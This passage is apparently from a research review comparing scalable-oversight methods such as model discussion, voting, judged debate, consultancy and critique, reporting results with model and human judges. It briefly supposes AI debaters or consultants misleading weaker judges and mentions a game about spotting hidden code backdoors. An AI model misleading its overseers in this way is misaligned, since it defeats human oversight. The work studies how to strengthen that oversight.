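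Discussion raises the average accuracy only if it favours right answers over wrong ones. Choi and colleagues tested an idealised version in which any copy that reached the right answer kept it. This version averaged 82.9% after five rounds, but it requires knowing the right answer. They also tried two practical substitutes. In one, a copy kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In the other, each copy adopted the majority's answer with a probability of 30%. Both raised the two-round average to about 76.3%, mostly by making the discussion behave more like a vote, but this was still just below the plain vote.

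In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) got a better result for discussion. They tested nine models on thirteen datasets, seven text-only and six with images. On text, a discussion among three copies of a model beat a vote over five answers for four of the five models, by 0.5 to 1.3 points, and lost by 0.2 for the fifth, though margins this small could partly be luck.

On questions with images, discussion scored at least two points higher than voting with every model, but some of that lead came from a set of medical images on which voting did badly. On that set, one model scored 52% when it answered directly, 52% after discussion and 32% by vote. The answers in the vote used step-by-step reasoning, which seems to have lowered the score on these images.

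Li and colleagues also tested a method that assigns one model to contradict another. For all five models, it did worse on text tasks than a single direct answer, by up to 13 points. In an ordinary discussion, a mix of three different models scored 72.9% on a set of text tasks, the same as the best team of identical copies. The worst team of identical copies scored 63.6%. Mixing models therefore protects an overseer who doesn't know which one is best, but it did no better than using copies of the best one.

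They then sorted 100 failed discussions by hand. In 65, the models had reinforced a shared mistake. In 17, the right answer came up during the discussion but the final step missed it. In the other 18, a correct model gave in to the majority or the discussion broke down through repetition or lost formatting. So shared errors caused far more of these failures than conformity did, and such errors would usually make a vote fail too. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often discussion reached the right answer when a vote would have got it wrong.

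### Do the other models' messages help?

A discussion gives each model a second attempt as well as new information. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) separated the two in *The Cost of Consensus*. They ran ten copies of a model for three rounds, then took a vote. In one comparison, each copy revised its own answer without seeing the others. In another, each copy read reasoning about unrelated problems. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small for current models, and tested them on GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with awkwardly large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult exam questions with four options.

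| Model and test | One answer | Discussion | Unrelated messages | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

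Discussion did much better than a single answer for Qwen on GSM-Hard. But revising alone did better than discussion in all six rows and used less than half as many tokens, although Llama's differences could be due to chance. Messages about unrelated problems also led to better results than discussion in five of the six rows. The prompt had warned each copy that the others might be wrong.

Bertalanič and Fortuna report conformity of up to 85.5%, the share of copies whose answer followed the most common answer of the previous round. This overstates how often copies switched to the majority answer. In the paper's additional experiments, the measure also counts copies that agreed with the majority from the start. The main figures probably do too, since copies that read about unrelated problems "conformed" about 25% of the time on MMLU-Hard, the rate expected by chance with four options.

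The rates at which models actually switched answers are more informative. On MMLU-Hard, the Qwen copies abandoned 12.9% of their right answers and corrected 18.9% of their wrong ones. Because about 60% of the answers were right to begin with, roughly eight out of every 100 answers went from right to wrong and eight from wrong to right, much as the unchanged-belief argument predicts. Ministral did far worse on GSM-Hard, where it abandoned 70.0% of its right answers and corrected only 10.7% of its wrong ones.

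The final vote also discarded right answers. On GSM-Hard, at least one of the ten Ministral copies had the right answer to 53.0% of the problems after discussion, but the vote was right on only 20.7%. Discussion isn't always the cause of this gap, since on MMLU-Hard the gap was larger for copies that revised alone than for copies that discussed, with all three models. Ten copies guessing at random among four options would also include a right answer about 94% of the time, so a right answer among the ten doesn't mean that any copy knew it.

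These experiments used identical copies of small models, so they provide little evidence about discussion between capable, different models. Identical copies tend to make the same mistakes and add little to one another's reasoning, and small models may be poor at telling a good argument from a bad one. The copies also had no assigned roles and saw only short extracts of one another's reasoning.

Bertalanič and Fortuna's smaller trials on 100 questions suggest that such details matter, but not in a consistent direction. A larger Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, still scored lower after discussion (58.6%) than after revising alone (63.0%). Discussion raised the score of a mixed team of Llama and Ministral from 50.0% to 62.0% on GSM-Hard, but lowered it from 54.5% to 48.0% on MMLU-Hard. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, improved from 86% to 90% on MMLU-Hard with discussion and to 87% when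 revising alone. On GSM-Hard, discussion lowered its score from 73% to 72%.

### Protecting a correct minority

One possible remedy is to keep the discussion as it is but count the votes differently. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 discuss 1,754 questions for two rounds. The models ended up split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of those (25.5%). Siding with the dissenter in only those 175 cases would have raised the group's accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

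Their system describes each split discussion with 22 measurements, such as how often participants endorsed each side's reasoning, whether the dissenter held its position throughout, and how GPT-4o rated the arguments. A small statistical model, trained on splits with known answers, estimates the chance that the dissenter is right. The system overturns the vote only when that chance is high.

The method overturned 48 votes, 39 of them correctly, which raised the group's accuracy by 1.71 points, about a sixth of the possible gain. This figure is probably inflated because He and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each dataset using the same predictions they then scored. With one cut-off for all the datasets, the gain was 1.08 points. Asking GPT-4o to read each discussion and pick the winner instead lowered accuracy by 1.37 points, because it recovered 70 right answers but discarded 94.

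Another approach is to control which messages each model reads. *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that measures how similar the models' conclusions and reasoning are after each round. A trained selector then chooses which messages each model sees next, and a second component adjusts the randomness of that model's reply. Showing each model fewer messages is probably not enough on its own. When Bertalanič and Fortuna cut the number of messages each Qwen copy read from nine to two, discussion still did no better than having each copy revise its answer alone.

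Both systems learn from exam questions with known answers, so an overseer would have to assume that the same signs identify a trustworthy dissenter on work that nobody can check.

### One model playing five doctors

A medical system from Microsoft provides some of the most favourable evidence. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The system starts with a few sentences about the patient, asks questions, orders tests and then commits to a diagnosis. A separate model holds the case file and reveals a finding only when the system asks for it.

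In Microsoft's MAI-DxO system, a single model plays five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and the second picks the tests that would best distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could refute it. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks for inconsistencies. They discuss the case until they agree to ask a question, order tests or give a diagnosis.

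The preprint also reports how OpenAI's o3 did without the roles:

| Set-up | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, saving money | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, for accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO matched o3's accuracy at less than a third of o3's cost, or exceeded it by 6.9 percentage points at slightly below o3's cost. Across models from several developers, it raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points.

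The roles may not explain all of MAI-DxO's advantage over o3 alone. The prompt for o3 alone only had instructions to order tests and ask questions until it could make a diagnosis, with nothing about cost or looking for evidence against a leading theory. MAI-DxO can also use a tool that tracks spending, and some of its gains come from combining several responses. A fairer comparison would give o3 alone the same advice, the same tool and the same number of attempts.

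Nori and colleagues also tested physicians from the United States and Britain, who averaged 20% correct. MAI-DxO's lead over them is strong evidence that it diagnoses well, but most of the lead comes from the underlying model, since o3 alone scored almost four times as high as the physicians.

MAI-DxO arguably isn't a debate under Motger and colleagues' definition, which excludes a single agent reflecting on its own work. But unlike models discussing exam questions, its doctors can order a test when they disagree, and the result favours the right diagnosis, which another opinion may not. The unchanged-belief argument doesn't apply to a group that keeps receiving new evidence. For the coffee report, the equivalent would be to rerun the analysis with the former drinkers counted separately.

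### What agreement is worth

In these experiments, discussion increased agreement much more reliably than accuracy. After discussing MMLU-Hard questions, an average of 90.1% of the Qwen copies gave the same answer, and the group was right 60.7% of the time. Copies that revised alone agreed less (81.7%) but were right more often (66.7%). The larger Qwen model reached 96.5% agreement on GSM-Hard with 58.6% accuracy, and no group changed its answer between the second and third rounds.

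The models' stated confidence was also a poor guide to whether their answers were right. On GSM-Hard, the Ministral copies reported an average confidence of 98% after discussion, but only 14% of their answers were right. They were just two percentage points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

The example with three copies shows that discussion can make agreement more common but less reliable. Before the discussion, all three give the same answer 28% of the time, and that answer is right in 77% of those cases. After one exchange, they agree about 42% of the time, but their shared answer is right in only 71% of those cases.

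Unanimity may have been an even weaker sign of a correct answer in He and colleagues' experiment. They count the majority as right in all 511 splits where the dissenter was wrong. If that is correct, all the remaining errors were on questions where all three models agreed, and unanimous answers were right about 74% of the time, no more often than the majority in a split. If both sides were wrong in some of those splits, unanimous answers were right more often than that.

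An overseer who wants to use agreement as evidence should therefore count the answers the models give before reading one another's. These answers can still share errors, but not because the models copied one another. If a model later changes its answer, the new agreement adds little evidence unless the model can point to something checkable, such as a faulty step, a source or a test result.

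## Experiments in which a weaker model judges a debate

Unlike a discussion, a judged debate leaves the decision to an outsider, who in oversight usually knows less than the debaters. Researchers imitate this by having a strong language model debate questions with known answers in front of a weaker model, which stands in for a person. The debaters are existing models that are prompted to debate but not trained to, so these experiments test how well a debate informs a judge but can't show whether competition teaches models to be honest.

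### Three choices that shape the result

If a question is about a long story that only the debaters have read, a few accurate quotations help the judge a great deal because it starts with almost no information. Better accuracy in this setting shows that debate can give a judge evidence, but not that the judge can follow reasoning beyond its own ability. Someone who has a whole report open and still can't tell whether its analysis is right needs help with the reasoning.

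The results also depend on how debaters and consultants get their sides. Consultancy does poorly compared with debate when researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, but much better when the consultant chooses its own side, which is usually correct.

Debate can also beat consultancy without helping the judge, because a one-sided argument may make the judge less accurate than no argument would. Only a comparison with the judge working alone can rule this out.

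*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) mainly tested the combination most favourable to debate, in which the debaters were assigned sides and could read a story hidden from the judge. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy or when answering without the story, and more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. Debate did no better than asking the judge directly in a few trials where the judge was the same model as the debaters and nothing was hidden from it.

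Kenton and colleagues widened the test that year to nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all types of task when the researchers assigned the sides. Compared with the judge alone, it did less well:

| Judge | Debate compared with the judge alone, source hidden | Debate compared with the judge alone, text questions with nothing hidden |
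|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

The results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges are the most informative, because Gemma was probably too weak to make use of an argument and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. In those results, debate brought a small benefit or none when no information was hidden from the judge. Even on the tasks with a source, every judge did best when it could read the source itself.

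Kenton's team also looked at the cases where the strong model argued for the answer it would have chosen. Without an opponent, judges believed it about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent, they caught many more of its wrong choices and rejected a few more of its right ones. This lowered overall accuracy on the hidden-source tasks, because the model chose correctly 88% of the time. Adding an opponent could still be worthwhile in training, where approving wrong answers does the most harm.

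### Five pairs of debater and judge

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues returned to the harder case, in which the judge sees everything. A proposer and a critic, who was free to agree with the proposer, gave two rounds of speeches, and the judge decided whether the proposer's solution was correct. The researchers compared this with open consultancy, which used the same proposer but no critic.

The code task used 976 competitive programming problems. The logic task used 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. The last column of the table comes from a review of transcripts with correct verdicts and shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself.

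| Debater / judge | Task | Solves alone (debater / judge) | Gain from debate in macro-F1 | Judge does its own checking (consultancy / debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88% / 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100% / 100% |
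| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 points | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 points | 67% / 53% |

The last two differences are small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt, it did better in consultancy, so the gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points, which is the more cautious estimate.

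Where debate helped, it mostly helped judges reject wrong solutions. The F1 score for wrong solutions rose by 21 to 25 points, and the score for right ones by only 4 to 7. A good critic gave the judge something specific to look at, such as an input that makes the program fail or a part of the grid that doesn't fit the proposed rule. A proposer's defence of its own work made judges more likely to approve the solution, whether or not it was right.

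Debate's gains in macro-F1 also appear in *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of right solutions approved and the share of wrong ones rejected. On this measure, debate gained 13 to 14 points on the same three pairs and about nothing on the other two. Macro-F1 alone could have exaggerated the gains, because it favours judges who give both verdicts about equally often. If half the solutions are right, a judge who approves half of them at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one who approves 90% at random gets 0.40. Consultancy pushes judges towards approval, so it might have scored lower for this reason alone. Every random judge gets 50% on balanced accuracy, however often it approves.

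On the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 was 15 to 19 points higher after a debate than after reading only the problem and the solution, so debate didn't beat consultancy only because consultancy misled the judge. Extra computation could also explain debate's advantage. Elasky and colleagues report that adding a second independent consultant didn't close the gap between consultancy and debate on code, but they haven't run this check on logic.

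### When a critic is worth hearing

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them as testimony. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and failed in the other two.

A debater that is better than its judge at solving the problems doesn't always improve the result. The larger Qwen model solved 8.5 percentage points more of the programming problems than its judge, and the larger gpt-oss model solved 8.7 points more than its own, yet the first pair gained 14 points from debate and the second gained almost nothing. In all five pairs, the debater did better at checking solutions than at solving problems, so that isn't enough to produce a gain either. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its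 judge at classifying solutions, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better, so neither could help its judge much.

These results may support only one condition, the critic's advantage over the judge. Even a judge that checks every claim gains nothing from a critic that is no better than itself. The lack of an advantage is enough to explain both failures, and no pair in the experiment combined a better critic with a careless judge. The two logic pairs also had much larger gaps in general ability than the code pairs, which makes the causes harder to separate. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs.

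It is also unclear how much the checking achieved. In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, as one would expect if the judge largely deferred to the critic. The larger Qwen judge was right in about 88% of cases when the critic was right, but only 47% when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop must come from difficulty, since critics make more mistakes on hard problems. Still, a judge can work through a problem step by step and then accept a false objection.

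In a later extension to mathematics problems, debate beat consultancy for the gpt-oss pair, which hadn't benefited on code, with a macro-F1 of 0.746 against 0.682. But the gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it read only the solution. The proposer's speeches had lowered the judge's score, and adding the critic brought it back to about the same level. Of the three pairs tested on mathematics, only the larger Qwen pair did better with a debate than with the solution alone (0.690 against 0.641).

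An overseer can measure the critic's advantage before relying on it. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing the critic and the judge separately on problems with known answers, and reading transcripts to see whether the judge checks anything. The test problems would have to resemble the real work, since the gpt-oss results varied by subject.

### One critique instead of a debate

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. On the three successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether it read the full debate or only the solution and the critic's opening statement. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant effect when they cut their debates from three rounds to one.

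An overseer who wants one verdict per answer can therefore save compute by asking for a single critique and skipping further rounds. The result is less encouraging for the theory of debate, in which each further round lets the judge settle harder questions. When a critique gives an input on which a program fails, the judge needs no second round. Longer exchanges might matter more when an objection is itself hard to check, or when the debaters have been trained to use them. Elasky and colleagues tested neither case.

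A more basic objection is that a critic who is free to agree is more like a second evaluator, whose opinion the judge reads, than an adversary. The proofs require an opponent who tries to win, but in this setup both sides can win. In Elasky's experiment, critics seldom invented objections and mostly erred by approving wrong solutions. A critic rewarded only for rejections might behave quite differently.

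Letting critics choose which position to defend makes the comparison cleaner, because none has to argue for an answer it would otherwise reject. But it also narrows the conclusion. If the critic is honest and better than the judge, the overseer could adopt the critic's verdict and do about as well. The reason to keep a judge is that the critic might not be trustworthy, and an experiment with cooperative critics can't measure how much protection the judge provides.

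### Working towards the point of disagreement

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* drops the contest altogether. Two consultants who have given different answers read each other's arguments and look for the *crux*, the premise or step on which they differ. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns. A weak judge then reads the exchange and answers the question.

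The researchers used 620 multiple-choice questions from three expert-level exams, choosing only questions on which exactly one of the two consultants was right at the start. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. Disagreement resolution led to 62.1% correct verdicts and standard debate to 49.2%. Other figures from the same experiment make this comparison look less impressive:

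| Method | GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Standard debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two independent arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger consultant's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Debate did no better than choosing between the two answers at random, which makes it a very weak baseline. Judges who read two independent arguments did almost eight points better than judges who read a debate. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points but beat independent arguments by only 5.1, and for the GPT-4o and Claude pair it did worse than independent arguments. On average, it also did slightly worse than always taking the stronger consultant's first answer.

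The debate rules weren't obviously unfair, since each debater defended its original answer rather than an assigned false one. The limit of 150 words per argument may have been tight for graduate-level science, but the choice of judges probably mattered more. With the GPT-4o and Claude pair, disagreement resolution was 6.3 points ahead of debate for the weakest judges but about three points behind for stronger ones.

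Taking the stronger consultant's answer is not quite a fair alternative either, because an overseer has to know which consultant is stronger. The researchers therefore ran a second test in which each consultant was initially right about half the time. Averaged over all the combinations of exam, consultants and judge, disagreement resolution scored about 59% and debate about 42%, so disagreement resolution did beat sticking with one consultant. On the hardest exam, however, discussion between GPT-4o and Claude led the judges to the right answer only about 35% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss.

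Once the consultants agreed, the judge repeated their answer in 605 of 607 cases. By the definitions used here, the method is a discussion followed by a judge who rarely intervenes, so its accuracy depends on whether the consultants persuade each other of the truth. The paper assumes that they are trying to. The experiment excluded pairs of consultants who shared an error from the start, and a pair who wanted to mislead the judge would have met little resistance.

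### Wider gaps and perfect players

The gap in ability between future models and their overseers will be wider than the gap between debaters and judges in these experiments. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats oversight as a contest between models of different general ability. In its debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, judges performed better as their general ability increased, while the debaters' performance stayed level as theirs did. This is to be expected between opponents, since one side's improvement can cancel the other's.

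The same work compared debate with three other games, including one about spotting hidden backdoors in code. According to a summary by Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success in every game fell as the overseen system grew stronger. A wider gap isn't always harmful, since Kenton's team had found that stronger debaters slightly raised judge accuracy. But the judge seems to need a minimum level of ability, which Gemma 7B lacked. In a study by Carro and colleagues, the weaker model judges also failed to correct their judgments through debate, though people succeeded.

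All these debaters may also be bad at debating. A 2026 experiment avoided this problem by replacing the language models with a computer search that plays perfectly. It used an image game from the original debate proposal. The judge is a small image classifier that sees only four of a picture's 36 squares. A consultant says what the picture shows and picks the four squares that best support its claim. In debate, an opponent picks two of the four squares to undermine the claim.

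The researchers first used a judge trained on randomly chosen squares. As the consultant became better at finding persuasive squares, its claims became less accurate on all six sets of images, by 3 to 23 percentage points, because it was finding rare combinations of squares that fooled the judge. With an opponent, accuracy stayed roughly level. At full strength, debate was more accurate than consultancy on every set, by 5 to 23 points.

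However, averaging the judge's verdicts over random squares, without any debaters, worked nearly as well as debate, which was at most 2.9 points better. When the researchers then trained the judge on the squares that each method produced, using a partial search to limit the computation, debate's advantage nearly disappeared. On handwritten digits, when the judge could also see the claim, consultancy reached 94.4% and the best version of debate reached 94.1%.

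In this game, the opponent mainly stopped the consultant from exploiting a naive judge. That is valuable if the judge can't be retrained, and people can be trained only so far. But it differs from the benefit in the proofs, where debate lets a judge settle questions it couldn't settle alone. The game is unlikely to show that second benefit, because the debaters can only reveal squares and can't give the judge any reasoning to use.

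### Which conflicts remain

Access to the source explains most of the difference between the early successes and Kenton's mixed results. Much of the rest depends on what debate is compared with. A critic can help a lot when a one-sided argument misleads the judge, as happened with the gpt-oss judge on mathematics. In Elasky's experiment on code and logic, the critic's advantage over the judge predicts which pairs benefit.

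It is harder to say why Elasky's team found large gains with nothing hidden from the judge, when Kenton's team had found so little. Elasky's critic could agree, while Kenton's debaters always took opposite sides. Elasky's judges also assessed one complete solution instead of choosing between two given answers, and Elasky's models were about two years newer. Nobody has tested these differences separately, and Elasky and colleagues say that their measure of the critic's advantage doesn't apply directly to debates with assigned sides.

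It is also unclear why judges in the disagreement experiment did only about as well as chance with debate. The judges were weak, which partly explains the result, but not why the same judges did better with two arguments that didn't respond to each other. The rebuttals may have made wrong answers more convincing, or they may only have made the exchange harder to follow.

The results may also depend on the debate format, since most of these debaters could write whatever they liked, while the protocols in the proofs specify how a debater must split a claim and which part the opponent may challenge. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study the free-form version in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. Comparing the two formats with the same models and questions would help show whether extra rounds fail because debate doesn't need them or because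 free-form debaters have no structure for using them.

Elasky also paired debaters only with judges from the same model family. A judge may find arguments from a model in its own family easier to follow, but the two are also more likely to share blind spots. A critic from another family could therefore be either more useful or less useful.

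## Experiments in which people judge a debate

A person judging a debate may be tired, in a hurry or already sure of the answer. Tests with model judges can't show how much this affects people's judgment, so several teams have run debates with human judges.

### Stories the judge has not read

The first experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Judges had to choose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one without reading the whole story.

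For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for each answer in at most 500 characters and pick short supporting quotations. The researchers then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds per question, with the story open on the screen. The workers were most accurate when they saw the quotations without the arguments, and least accurate when they saw only the story. In a follow-up survey, a quarter of respondents said they mistrusted the arguments.

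Those arguments didn't respond to each other. Later that year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They kept the best 16 of 32 judges and allowed five minutes per judgment. When the judges saw only quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5% of the time, and otherwise abstained. When they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

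Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 by hiding the story completely from judges and letting them ask questions for as long as they wanted. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, acted as both debaters and judges. In 413 sessions, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between people and 74% after a session with one human consultant. When GPT-4 argued instead, the figures were 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy. GPT-4 quoted little, often repeated its quotations and defended false claims unconvincingly. Judges rejected its false claims 87% of the time, compared with 60% for those of human consultants.

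Judges were also ranked on a score that punished overconfidence,

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the probability the judge gave to the right answer and $t$ is the number of extra rounds the judge asked for. Saying "50–50" at once scores −1. The average after human debates was −0.89, and the other three set-ups averaged between −1.16 and −1.24, worse than not trying. A judge who is 99% sure of the wrong answer scores about −6.6, so a few such mistakes can outweigh many correct verdicts.

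In 2024, Khan and colleagues improved the model debaters by having GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model call rated most persuasive. They chose 21 judges from 30 recruits after screening, and these judges made 953 judgments in the test phase. The judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. People who can read the whole story score at least 89%. Letting judges question the debaters did not change their accuracy. When judges were wrong, it was usually because the honest debater had chosen poor quotations.

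It isn't clear how much of the gain over unaided judges came from the arguments. Unlike Parrish's team, Michael's and Khan's teams didn't compare debate with quotations for both answers. But quotations alone don't explain why judges did better with debate than with consultancy, because Michael's human consultants quoted more text per round than the debaters did. Consultants could leave out evidence against their side, while in a debate the opponent can supply it. In 52% of the consultancies that misled the judge, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

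### People who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested judges who had opinions about the subject, unlike judges in experiments that used stories they hadn't read. The researchers screened 650 people and chose 34 with mainstream views on Covid-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones, before and after hearing from GPT-4o. The study collected 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

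Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics. Each group gained about seven points from debate, so the difference arose because consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate and the sceptics more accurate. The difference between the groups could have been due to chance, according to an analysis that allowed for the same people judging several claims.

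The consultancy sessions also show how persuasive a false argument can be. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge abandoned it in 71 of 140 sessions (51%). When a consultant correctly argued against a judge's wrong answer, the judge changed it in 62 of 83 sessions (75%).

Debate made judges less overconfident than consultancy did, but their confidence was still not very useful. Their *Brier score*, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

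### Checking an AI that is usually right

Most people now use AI systems that are usually right, which makes the errors easier to miss than those of a consultant who is wrong half the time. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The participants saw GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time, and knew that they were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half of them also received a checklist that GPT-4 had written for each answer.

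People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. After roughly 16 hours of research each, both groups did about as well as if they had accepted every answer GPT-4 gave. Their confidence in its answer rose during the research even when the answer was wrong. Several participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Experts who reviewed the lists for the wrong answers thought only 39% of the suggestions would lead a layperson towards the truth.

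A pilot experiment with 192 people tested something closer to debate. Everyone could chat with GPT-3.5, and half also read a short model-written argument for each answer. The arguments may have helped, since accuracy was 73% with them and 69% without, but the model people were checking scored 75% on its own.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and others, in which people chatting with a model did better than either people or the model alone. On exam questions, people were most accurate when they asked the model nothing, and their accuracy fell as conversations got longer. Hard questions probably led to longer conversations, which would explain part of this. But the pattern also fits people answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. That strategy improves the score, but it provides no oversight on the questions people can't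 answer themselves, where oversight is most needed.

The gains in the earlier experiments don't rule out this problem, because Michael's and Khan's teams compared debate with a consultant who argued for an assigned side. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method with human judges had beaten a leading model that was free to give its own answer.

### One debate per person

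In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published the largest human experiment so far, with 507 participants. Each person judged only one exchange, so nobody could learn from earlier debates. The questions covered ten scientific developments that most people know little about, such as bioprinted organs and mirror-image molecules.

Participants first chose between two general statements, such as that people have built supersonic aircraft or that they haven't. They then answered a narrower question, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. Someone who thinks such aircraft never existed will probably get the narrower question wrong too. The researchers wanted about half the people in each condition to start with the true general belief. Where the split was too uneven, they removed responses at random from the larger group.

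Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the narrower question for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn, and participants answered it again. Two other groups also read a debate and answered before starting a discussion, and those answers provide more evidence about debate.

| What people did | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
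|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Read a debate before a discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Read a debate before a discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |

The main result is one group's rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, the only change in the table that was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. That group also started lowest and so had the most room to improve. Across all three debate groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of about ten points is smaller, but it comes from 324 people instead of 92 and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

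Consultancy produced no gain, but Carro and colleagues don't report a direct test of debate against consultancy with human judges. The groups also differed at the start, when 60% of the consultancy group held the true general belief, compared with 51% of the main debate group. Based on the published counts, the main debate group gained about 19 points more than the consultancy group (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 36). With all three debate groups included, the difference is about 13 points (−3 to 28). Debate probably did better, but the consultancy group, with 80 people, was too small to be sure.

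People who questioned a consultant gave up 44% of their right answers and 41% of their wrong ones, which is what would happen if many of them followed a consultant who was right half the time. After a debate, people gave up 16% of their right answers and 35% of their wrong ones. Consultancy also raised average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale without improving accuracy.

Even so, people who started with the false general belief were still wrong more often than right after every debate. It is also unclear whether a correction carries over to related questions. When another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, 58.4% were right. That is close to the main group's result, but not clearly better than guessing.

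### Votes and discussions among people

To see whether groups would do better, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of these individual judgments into 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate but never met. A majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to the votes of more confident people, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. The weighted vote was the most accurate method, but after the debate it was right in only two more groups than the plain majority vote.

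After a debate, people were more often right when they were more confident. Accuracy was 61.3% across all judgments and 74.0% across those made with at least 75% confidence. An overseer could use people's confidence to decide which cases need a second look.

Live discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In the third group in the table, people met in chat rooms of two to four, with a neutral coordinator, for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. People who talked to two models went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Collecting separate votes takes less time than a discussion, and in this experiment skipping the discussion did not reduce accuracy.

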